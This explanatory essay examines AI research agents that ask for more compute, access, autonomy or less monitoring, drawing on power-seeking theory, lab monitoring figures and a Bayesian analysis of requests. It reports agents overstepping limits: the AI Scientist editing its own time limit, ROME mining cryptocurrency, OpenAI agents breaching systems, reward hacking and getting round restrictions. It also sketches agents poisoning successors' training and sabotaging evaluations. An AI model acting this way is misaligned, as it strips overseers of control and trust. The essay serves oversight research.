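# When automated researchers ask for more compute, access or autonomy

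## What automated researchers are given and what they can ask for

An automated researcher is an AI agent, or a group of them, that plans, runs and reports research with little step-by-step human direction. The agent is usually a language model that can write and run programs, read the results and choose what to try next. AI companies use such agents to build more AI systems. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes giving them a growing share of that work. The companies limit how much compute the agents can use, what they can access and what they can decide on their own. An agent can ask for looser limits, and an obvious reason it could give is that they would speed up its research.

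In a simplified, invented example, an agent tests changes to how a company trains its models. It has 64 processors, enough for two training runs at a time. Each run lasts a day, forty runs remain, and an engineer approves each new pair before it starts, so the work will take about three weeks. The agent tells the team that with 512 processors it could do sixteen runs at once and finish in three days, provided the engineer stops approving runs in advance.

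The agent's message is a request, an open appeal to an overseer for more compute (computing power), access or autonomy, or for less monitoring. The overseer is the person, team or reviewing model with authority to grant or refuse it. A grant is what the overseer allows in reply, including its size, duration and conditions, and it may differ from the request. Forty runs in batches of sixteen make three batches, so the team could lend the processors for three days and still require approval for each batch. The engineer would then give three approvals instead of twenty.

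### The work and the limits around it

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The research institute Epoch AI divides it more finely, into more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The agent in the example might start with the hypothesis that a model learns more if it sees its training data in a different order. The agent writes the code, picks a test that would reveal a difference, launches the runs and watches them for faults. It then compares the scores and writes a report that recommends for or against the change. A person decides whether the change goes into the company's next large model.

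Few outsiders have watched agents take a research question all the way to a paper. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes one such test, in which a Princeton-led team that included Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz and Stephan Rabanser gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents had compute, thousands of dollars in credits for calling AI models, and six days. The unpublished papers' authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. Both runs ended with hours remaining and more than half of the credits unspent, although the agents could check their usage and had been encouraged to spend. The agents also broke explicit rules on exploration time and paper length. Two cases, judged by reviewers who knew that an AI had written the papers, are too few to support general claims, but they give an overseer a reason to check whether the budget is limiting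 an agent before increasing it.

Automated researchers work within four limits. The compute budget caps how much processing an agent may use, and it may include discretionary compute, which the agent can use for experiments without human approval. Access covers the systems, data, credentials and networks the agent may use. Autonomy is the range of decisions it may make without human approval. Monitoring means that people or software check what it does, during the work or afterwards.

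These limits change over time, and changing one can change another. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes two changes from that summer. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that runs training programs in isolated compartments, and later restored it with heavy restrictions. On August 7, it confined its Astra model to higher-security environments because early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the critical level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. Over the following week, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting where Astra could run therefore also reduced its compute, and researchers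 used most of the freed processors for other models. Loosening such a restriction would presumably have the reverse effect, so granting a request for access alone may also give a model much more compute.

### The four kinds of request

An agent can ask for any of the four limits to be relaxed, by requesting more compute, wider access, more autonomy or less monitoring. Granting each kind of request changes what could go wrong. In each case the overseer has to consider separately whether the agent may have poor judgement and whether it may be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The examples of misaligned agents below are forecasts of what such an agent could do if its request were granted.

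More compute multiplies what an agent can already do. With 512 processors, an agent that has misread its own results can run many more experiments based on the mistake before anyone notices. A misaligned agent could divert the processors to its own ends. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that it might use them to improve its hacking skills and so get round the company's safeguards. Extra compute also makes more work for the overseer even when the agent is sound, because automated researchers produce experiments, code and decisions that need review at a faster rate, as Chan and colleagues note.

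An agent with access only to its own experiments can spoil only those. If it can also write to the training data of the company's next model, a careless edit damages that model, and a deliberate one could shape the model's behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues treat this as the central danger. They describe a misaligned agent that uses its position as an insider to influence training so that its successor shares its misalignment, and that sabotages the evaluations that would have revealed the problem. A company can revoke an agent's access quickly, but it can't recall data the agent has already sent elsewhere.

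Requests for autonomy concern decisions, which Pistillo and colleagues divide into two sorts. Direction-setting means choosing which questions to study and which experiments to run. An agent with this power wastes months on dull questions if its judgement is poor, and if it is misaligned it could steer the company towards kinds of model that are hard to monitor. Authorization means approving steps whose effects would be severe or hard to undo if they were mistaken, such as starting an expensive training run, releasing a model, scaling up experiments or weakening the oversight of AI agents. Autonomy that covered the last two would let an agent approve its own requests for compute and lighter monitoring, so overseers should look most closely at requests for autonomy. For now, companies keep such decisions with people. OpenAI says that its people still choose what the research should aim at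 and which findings deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system.

Less monitoring makes people less likely to notice an agent misusing the powers it already has, and slower to notice when they do, but it gives the agent no new powers. The phrase "fewer human checks" can hide the difference between less monitoring and more autonomy. Requiring an engineer to approve a run before it starts limits the agent's autonomy, whereas having an engineer read the logs the next morning is monitoring.

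Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. All four kinds of request can widen this gap, since more compute, access or autonomy tends to increase the oversight needed, and less monitoring reduces the oversight the process gets. An agent in a hurry might well combine these requests, which would widen the gap further.

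According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on figures that Anthropic published in September 2026, every action by Anthropic's agents passes through an automated monitor, usually within seconds, before it takes effect. The monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 actions. A second system reads records of the work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from these numbers that people review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. That figure understates how much people see, because it covers only the safety monitors' flags and leaves out the researchers who read their own agents' results. Still, an agent at Anthropic that asked for less monitoring would mostly be asking for fewer automated checks, and checks that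 take seconds can account for little of a three-week delay. Waiting for people could account for more, since Anthropic has estimated, in a figure that Pistillo and colleagues quote, that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input.

### Asking, taking and the length of a grant

An agent that asks for more leaves the decision to the overseer, whereas one that takes more makes the decision itself. Suppose the agent in the example finds a colleague's password in a shared folder and uses it to start jobs on the other 448 processors. The experiments finish as soon as they would have with permission, but nobody had the chance to refuse, and perhaps nobody knows. The compromise of OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026 was a case of taking. It is poor evidence about requests, because an agent that breaks through limits may never have asked for anything, and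 one that asks every day may always accept the answer. Asking and taking could still have the same motive, in particular an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other aim.

Some conduct falls between asking for resources and taking them without permission. An agent might make a request but promise to finish in three days when its own estimate is ten, so that the overseer consents based on a false claim. It might also receive processors for one experiment and misuse them by running another. Agents can also start subagents within their existing permissions, so a person who launches one agent may soon be responsible for several without having received any request. OpenAI includes these subagents when it counts how many agents its researchers run at once.

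Requests also differ in how long the permission lasts. A permission escalation is a request to take one action outside the agent's current technical limits. If an agent without an internet connection asks to download one named dataset, the overseer can check the address and the purpose, and the permission ends with the download. Approval systems already handle requests of this size. A standing grant covers actions that nobody has specified yet. An internet connection for the whole project would let the agent fetch any dataset and also send data out, so the overseer has to judge how the agent is likely to behave rather than a particular action. The request for 512 processors is also for a standing grant, because the agent could run anything on them for three days. Repeated escalations can amount to a standing grant too. An overseer who approves two hundred downloads one at a time has in practice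 allowed downloading without ever considering it as a policy.

### How much research agents already do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch them, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. The agent in the example, which both launches and monitors runs, would therefore be good at monitoring them but unreliable at launching them.

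Researchers' use of agents has grown faster than the agents' success. The median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges for its models, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026), a news account of the same report, puts the time agents spent working at 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the May figure. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount.

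Anthropic measures something different, namely how the work divides between people and its model Claude. It uses a scale of automation levels from AL0 to AL5, which comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal to list the tasks of AI research as the US database O\*NET lists those of ordinary jobs. In outline the levels are:

- AL0: AI plays no part in the task.
- AL1: AI is handy now and then, for looking something up or polishing a text.
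- AL2: AI assists and speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives the work and reviews all of it.
- AL3: AI collaborates. It does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.
- AL4: AI leads. It completes most of the task from a general instruction, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the output.
- AL5: AI works autonomously, with little or no human involvement.

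On this scale, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured has reached AL5. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

The levels measure how much of a task an agent does, not what it may decide. An agent could lead every task it receives and still have no authority to add a processor to its budget. The rise to 26% therefore does not support the conclusion Pistillo and colleagues draw from it, that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions, including decisions about safety and deployment. A person still approves the output at AL4, and they describe decision-making as the function that companies have handed over least.

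These numbers are the companies' own measurements, and none is simple to interpret. OpenAI warned, as Infobae reports, that part of the rise in success may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out uncertain outcomes. It also counts everyone in its research organisation, including managers, as a "researcher". Anthropic built its index from Slack messages and other internal records, using a scale whose inventors call their own ratings quite subjective. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans for independent evaluators to monitor figures like these, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams.

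## Why a research agent would want more than it has

An agent may want more processors simply because its experiments would finish sooner. According to the instrumental-goal argument, compute, access and freedom from approval requirements help with almost every task, so an overseer can expect an agent to pursue them even if the overseer doesn't know its other aims. An agent "wants" something here if it tends to choose actions that would get it, whether or not it has feelings.

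### From any goal to more resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that a system with goals of any kind will have reason to acquire resources. Such a system can pursue its goals better if it understands and improves its own workings. As it improves itself, it will come to express its goals as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is, and to act roughly like the rational agents described in economics. It then has reason to protect that function from changes, to protect itself from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". Training an agent to keep within its limits might be one way to counteract them.

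Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, splits the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Those resources include computing power, and having more of it lets an agent run faster and for longer. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other aims.

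Applied to the earlier example, in which an agent with 64 processors asks for 512 and an end to advance approval, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent has a final goal, such as finding the best order for the training data.
2. With 512 processors it is more likely to reach that goal in the time available. The same would be true if it wanted to design a cheaper chip, please the engineer or copy itself to another company's computers.
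3. The agent is capable enough to work this out.
4. It therefore has a reason to get the processors, and it acts on that reason unless something outweighs it.

Fewer constraints help in much the same way. If runs no longer need the engineer's approval in advance, the agent can still do everything it could before, including asking for the engineer's opinion, and can also do things the engineer would have refused.

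Bostrom limits the thesis in several ways. An agent may not seek a resource if getting it would use up more than it brings, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. He says nobody fully understands how rivals with similar powers complicate the thesis. The thesis also predicts what an agent will value, but not what it will do to get it. An agent short of processors could ask for more, take them, or rewrite its code to need fewer.

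### Power in a small decision graph

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the argument for a simplified agent. The agent moves through a Markov decision process, a set of states in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of later rewards, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

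Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state by averaging how well the agent could do from there under many different reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

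In the paper's example, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't come back from any of them. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so its power there is 1/2, the average of one random number. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in whichever has the higher reward, so its power there is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. The left-hand room also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them, and its power there is between 1/2 and 2/3. If a room had sixteen states the agent could stay in, its power there would be 16/17, or about 0.94.

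Agents would often go to a state where they have more power, though the extra power alone doesn't guarantee it. If we leave out the left-hand room, three states remain, and rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 can be assigned to them in six ways. A patient agent shuts down in the two cases where shutdown has the 0.9 reward, and goes right in the other four, where the best state is in the right-hand room. Any three different rewards give the same four-to-two split.

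Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open. They mean that if you take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the side with more options as favour the side with fewer. The proof requires the side with more options to contain a copy of the other, so that every reward function favouring the smaller side has a partner that favours the larger.

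The theorem assumes a finite number of states and an optimal agent that always knows which state it is in. The paper acknowledges that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole situation. Its result on avoiding shutdown also assumes an agent that cares about its average reward over an endless future, whereas the agent in the example has a three-week project. Counting every shuffle equally ignores that developers choose rewards for a purpose. The paper concedes this too, but adds that choosing well may be hard. The theorem only indirectly supports the idea that an agent would want more compute. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

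Even within the model, an action that brings more power can be optimal under fewer reward functions. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. A request for compute could work the same way. Suppose an agent can start either of two experiments today, or wait a day for a grant that would let it run either of those or a third. If the value of each experiment is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so the grant brings more power. But an agent that slightly dislikes delay will wait only if it values the third experiment most, which happens about one time in three.

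### What the critics dispute

Bostrom infers that agents will pursue whatever it would help them to have. Gallow rejects that inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and could fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first. Requests also have drawbacks, since the agent has to wait for an answer and an overseer who refuses may start watching it more closely.

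Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with desires picked at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would choose. In a single decision between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, it is slightly more likely to prefer actions that leave less to chance. In his example with three actions, the probabilities of preferring each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also finds a bias towards preserving current desires and towards actions that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such, although an action that allows more choices later may also bring more resources.

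Gallow disagrees with Turner's team partly because their agents can care about different things. The patient agent in the Turner team's decision graph cares only about where it ends up. Gallow's agent may also care about how it gets there. If it most wants to compute the digits of pi, it may prefer to keep computing rather than stop to seize more hardware. An agent has to do something to get a larger budget, and random desires are as likely to count against that act as for it. A research agent could be of either sort, because its developers reward results but also try to train it to value respecting limits for its own sake.

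Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal realization:** certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** those agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

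Thorstad points out that most people sometimes pursue money, and he hopes to receive his own salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument that AI will disempower humanity has to show that AI would pursue power to that extreme, and he thinks the theorems by Turner and colleagues support only weaker claims. They show that the agents studied tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown, which falls far short of showing that they would want to rule anyone.

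Thorstad also doubts the model of the agent. The agent has to be clever enough to overpower humanity, yet the theorems represent it with simple reinforcement learning (training by reward), which leaves little room for weighing reasons against overpowering humanity. A system trained with rewards may reason in far richer ways. The theorems also have little bearing on agents with moral understanding. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most ways of reassigning moral value among those acts would rank something other than helping highest, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to attack her.

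In another objection, Thorstad replaces the decision graph's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland contains a copy of each room, so the theorem now implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sophisticated agent might see that these states are much alike and treat Dreamland as another kind of shutdown, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do. If the agent would instead go to Dreamland, its designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

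In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises similar objections to an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which deals with resources directly. In their model, an agent moves resources between regions of the universe. It strips any region it doesn't care about if it can use the resources elsewhere, and it strips a region it does care about if the gain is large enough. If the regions were computing clusters, an agent that gave no weight to other teams' jobs would take their processors. Thorstad replies that the designers presumably set the weights and could set them high. The paper argues that none of the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis establishes it in a form strong enough to support the argument that AI will disempower humanity.

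Much of this criticism doesn't undermine the expectation that an agent will ask for more compute. An agent needs to pursue its goal only mildly to ask for 448 more processors, and asking is much easier and less risky than robbing a bank. The point about designers does apply, because a company decides what it rewards. An agent that has learned to finish as fast as possible may ask for more compute much more often than one that has learned to finish within its budget.

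### When power-seeking is a safe prediction

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees with the critics that nobody had yet proved the general claim, and tries to work out how much of it is true. He considers agents that choose a path through a decision tree to maximise expected utility. At any point in the tree, an agent's possible plans give it a set of lotteries, each assigning probabilities to the final outcomes. An agent has more power when that set is larger. His only assumptions about the agent's goals are that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes and that every outcome is equally likely to be the one it favours.

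He compares four definitions of "larger", two of which are most relevant to a grant. Under the first, an agent keeps every lottery it had and gains at least one. An agent with unknown goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, if it picks at random when both positions are equally good. Dropping the engineer's approvals might meet this definition if the agent can still consult the engineer.

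The second definition requires the set to grow in every direction, so that whatever lottery the agent had, it can now shift a little more probability towards the outcomes it prefers. Such an agent is practically certain to choose more power, and will accept some risk to get it if the risk is small enough. Tarsney gives compute as an example, along with money and energy, but says this involves "quite a bit of idealization". Few real choices satisfy either definition, because nearly every option rules out something else. For example, if the team raises the agent's allocation from 64 processors to 512 for three days and then takes all 512 away, the agent can no longer run a slow follow-up.

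Tarsney's other two definitions allow for such trade-offs by comparing the sets after relabelling the outcomes, but they support weaker predictions, and neither can rank every pair of positions. He proves that, without some information about agents' goals, no definition can rank every pair and still predict what agents choose. The proof works for three or more outcomes. In an example with four, one grant lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be content with anything except one disaster values the first grant at 1 and the second at 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome values them at 1/3 and 1/2. An overseer therefore may not be able to tell from the thesis alone whether an agent would rather have more compute or wider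 access.

The prediction becomes firmer when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that attractive unless they already expected to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. Where many agents check one another and seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little. A research agent whose processors the company can take back tomorrow is clearly in that situation. It may also be averse to seeking power, a possibility Tarsney leaves for further work, and he doesn't claim that real agents' goals are close to random.

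### Three agents with the same request

Agents with very different motives could send the message about 512 processors. One such agent needs them for its task and has no use for them after the last run. If the team offers a three-day loan and still requires the engineer to approve each batch, this agent loses almost nothing by accepting.

The second agent is over-eager. It works only on its assigned task, but it cares more about speed or certainty than the team does. Bostrom describes an extreme case, an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to count them again and again, as long as checking has no downside for the agent and no other action would serve its goal better. A research agent might repeat its forty runs with different random starting values, then do so again, sincerely believing that the team would want this. It could also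 treat the engineer's approvals as nothing but delays, although one of them might have caught a mistake.

The third agent has its own aims. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) considers the hypothesis that sufficiently intelligent and strategic agents will, by default, have incentives to gain and keep power because it helps them pursue their objectives. Such an agent might want the processors for work nobody assigned. It wouldn't need to lie about the three days, because the arithmetic is correct.

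The difference between the agents might show only on the last day. Each run uses 32 processors, and the third batch has only eight runs, so 256 of the 512 processors would be free. The first agent leaves them idle, the second repeats experiments on them, and the third can use them for its own purposes. But if the third agent expects larger grants later, it may leave them idle like the first.

Some agents want no more than they have, as the unspent credits in the Princeton-led test suggest.

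### What a request reveals

An overseer who can't see an agent's motives can still use Bayes' rule to work out how much a request should change their suspicion, if they know how often each kind of agent makes such a request. All the numbers that follow are invented to show the method.

Suppose there is a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49, that an agent has hidden aims, as the third agent does. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how often agents with hidden aims make the request divided by how often other agents do. If agents with hidden aims ask for compute 60% of the time and others 30%, the ratio is 2. The odds become 2 to 49, a chance of about 4%. If agents with hidden aims ask for less monitoring 20% of the time and others 1%, the ratio is 20. The odds become 20 to 49, a chance of about 29%.

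A request for less monitoring is stronger evidence of hidden aims than a request for more compute, even though agents with hidden aims ask for compute more often. Ordinary agents have many innocent reasons to ask for compute, but little reason to ask for less monitoring when the checks take only seconds.

The table applies the same rates to 10,000 agents and divides those without hidden aims into over-eager and ordinary ones. In this hypothetical, over-eager agents ask for compute 60% of the time and for less monitoring 10% of the time, and ordinary agents never ask for less monitoring.

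| Kind of agent | Number | Ask for more compute | Ask for less monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| Over-eager | 980 | 588 | 98 |
| Ordinary | 8,820 | 2,352 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 3,060 | 138 |

Most of the agents that ask for compute are ordinary. The 138 that ask for less monitoring all either are over-eager or have hidden aims, so with these numbers the request is a reason for concern, even though over-eagerness is the more likely explanation. Of the 200 agents with hidden aims, 160 never ask for less monitoring, so an agent that doesn't ask is only slightly less likely to have hidden aims (1.6% rather than 2%).

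If an agent asks for both, multiplying the two ratios would give odds of 40 to 49, or about 45%. This is right only if, within each group, agents that make one request are no more likely than the rest to make the other. An agent in a hurry might make both for the same reason, and then the second request adds little evidence. The agent in the example makes a different kind of request, for autonomy, when it asks to drop advance approval, so the overseer would need another pair of rates.

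The results depend heavily on rates that nobody knows. If 10% of agents without hidden aims asked for less monitoring, instead of 1%, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and the chance of hidden aims would rise to only 4%. Measuring the rate for agents with hidden aims requires knowing which agents have them, which is what the overseer is trying to find out. Researchers could train agents to have a secret aim and count their requests, but agents whose aims arise by accident may behave differently.

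Theory can't supply the missing numbers either. Tarsney makes no claim about how much likelier power-seeking is, except in the case where an agent is certain to choose more power. He explains that any such figure would generally require precise assumptions about how goals are distributed among agents.

How often other agents ask for more is easier to observe, but it depends on their circumstances. An agent with idle processors has little reason to ask for more compute, and one told to report every obstacle may ask all the time. A rate measured at one company, or even on one project, may not hold for the next.

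An agent with hidden aims may also avoid asking for less monitoring once it learns that overseers find such requests suspicious. If its rate of asking fell from 20% to 1%, the same as other agents', such a request would no longer be evidence of hidden aims.

The agents in a company are also not independent of one another, although the table assumes they are. Thousands of them may be copies of one model. If that model has hidden aims, most of its copies may share them, so the 2% would describe the overseer's uncertainty about the model rather than the proportion of agents at fault. The overseer could then learn little more from fifty copies' requests than from one.

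## What research agents are told about limits and what they have done

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. If the agent with 64 processors runs on one of these models, its developer has already given it some guidance on when to ask for more.

### Rules on scope, resources and disagreement

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has two rules about resources, both at the "root" level, so no developer or user can override them. One says that a model may pursue only the goals its instructions call for, and it lists "accumulating compute, data, credentials, or other resources" among the aims a model must not adopt. The model may still consider such things strictly as a means of carrying out its instructions. An agent that wants 512 processors only to finish forty runs therefore doesn't break this rule.

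The other rule requires the agent and its user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers the subgoals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or use, and when it must stop for approval. OpenAI suggests keeping the scope as a written record, with fields for the permitted tools, maximum cost and deadline. For the agent in the example, the record might specify 64 processors, three weeks, and approval before each pair of runs. Every scope must have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. Agents may not hack, deceive, acquire resources or start subagents unless their instructions explicitly authorise it, and any subagents must keep to the same scope.

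OpenAI allows no exceptions, even for an action that "seems to be in the user's best interest". If an agent can't finish within its scope, or could do substantially better with a wider one, it should tell the user and seek approval. Because OpenAI instructs its models to make requests like the one in the example, such a request is weaker evidence of hidden aims. In the earlier invented calculation, agents without hidden aims asked for more compute 30% of the time. If training raised that to 50%, and agents with hidden aims still asked 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio would fall from 2 to 1.2. A request would then raise the chance of hidden aims from 2% to only about 2.4%.

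The rule is less clear about the engineer's approvals. OpenAI wants a scope to be no broader, and to grant no more access, than the work needs, which favours keeping the approvals. But it also warns against a scope so narrow that people have to confirm trivial steps, because they may get used to confirming everything. An agent arguing against the approvals could cite that warning, and the engineer could answer that starting a day-long training run isn't trivial.

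Both rules date from September 2025, when OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compared the agent to a consultant working within an agreed scope. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 revision lists changes on teenagers, false premises and models' awareness of their own limits, and unspecified small edits. It mentions no change to these two rules. OpenAI wrote the document for the models in its products, and says those models don't yet fully reflect it.

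Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways, to express disagreement through legitimate channels, and to be willing to refuse power it shouldn't have. This last request goes further than OpenAI's scope rule because it applies even when a person offers the power. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes three related lines from the constitution, which say that Claude should not sabotage its tasks or secretly hold back effort, should not deceive or manipulate those it answers to, and should behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Under both companies' rules, an agent may argue against a limit, but it must do so openly and then respect the decision.

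### The AI Scientist and ROME

In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system in which language models proposed experiments, edited the code, ran it and wrote up the results as papers. When one experiment ran past its limit of 7,200 seconds, the agent proposed editing the program to raise the limit. It didn't ask anyone for more time, and nobody was there to answer because the system edited and ran experiments in an automatic loop. Another time, it changed the program so that the program would relaunch itself. Sakana's researchers noticed both edits, published them as "bloopers", and advised people to isolate any code that such a system runs.

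Some commentators saw the edits as a small real example of an instrumental goal. A reader who examined Sakana's released code disagreed. The agent's job was to edit the experiment program repeatedly, and the time limit it changed seems to have been inside that program, beside the network's training code. The released instructions didn't tell the agent to leave the limit alone. The reader also traced the self-launching edit to the instructions, which said that "we will run the command" after each change. This meant that a separate program would run it, but the agent apparently took it to mean that its own change should. Another commentator compared the agent to a junior engineer who lengthens a test's time limit because the aim seems to be to make the test pass.

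The published screenshots match nothing in the released logs, so the reader had to reconstruct an earlier version of the system. If that version contained an instruction that has since disappeared, the verdict on the time limit could change. On the available evidence, misunderstanding explains both edits well. The edits still aren't harmless, because a limit can't constrain an agent that can change it by mistake.

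A team at Alibaba reported that the company's cloud firewall raised alerts about its training servers while its agent model, ROME, was learning by trial and error to carry out tasks on computers. The people running the training hadn't noticed the problem themselves. The team compared the times of the alerts with its training logs and concluded that the agent had, among other things, diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Its tasks didn't call for mining, and it hadn't asked for permission.

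The evidence that the agent was responsible comes from the team itself and doesn't establish the agent's motive. The mining fits the theory of instrumental goals, but a model in training tries many commands, including ones it has seen in text, so it may have started mining with no plan for the proceeds. If the team's account is right, ROME used compute for something outside its task, whereas the AI Scientist tried to get more time for its assigned experiment.

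### Incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model designed for long tasks had misbehaved during internal use. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, according to *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a blog post by a specialist in testing chips and self-driving cars. This research task is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. OpenAI paused internal use of the model while it built new safeguards.

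*OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, praises OpenAI for the pause and for publishing the details, and agrees that helping a model remember its instructions can make incidents rarer. But thezvi thinks the incidents point to a deeper fault, a readiness to "use early forms of instrumental convergence to complete the assigned task" even when this means getting round instructions. A reminder should help if the model had lost track of a restriction after hours of work, but would give it no new information if it remembered the restriction and worked around it.

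In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later named four patterns that contributed. The agents found unintended ways to score well (reward hacking), kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI didn't list gathering resources for their own sake. Persistence is the most relevant pattern for research agents because, under the Model Spec, an agent that can't finish within its limits should stop and ask.

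Most of OpenAI's evidence about everyday use comes from automated monitoring. *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, a news summary, describes a system that has reviewed tens of millions of records of internal coding agents' work and flags suspicious ones within 30 minutes. Circumventing restrictions was among the most common kinds of misaligned behaviour it found, along with deception and concealed uncertainty. The system identified every incident that employees had reported, and others that they hadn't. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's figures that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of the records for review. The actual rate of misbehaviour could be higher or lower, because the monitor may have missed some cases and some of those it escalated may be innocent.

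OpenAI doesn't publish every incident it knows about. In September 2026, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The published cases are therefore a selection, and we can't infer from their number how often agents exceed their limits.

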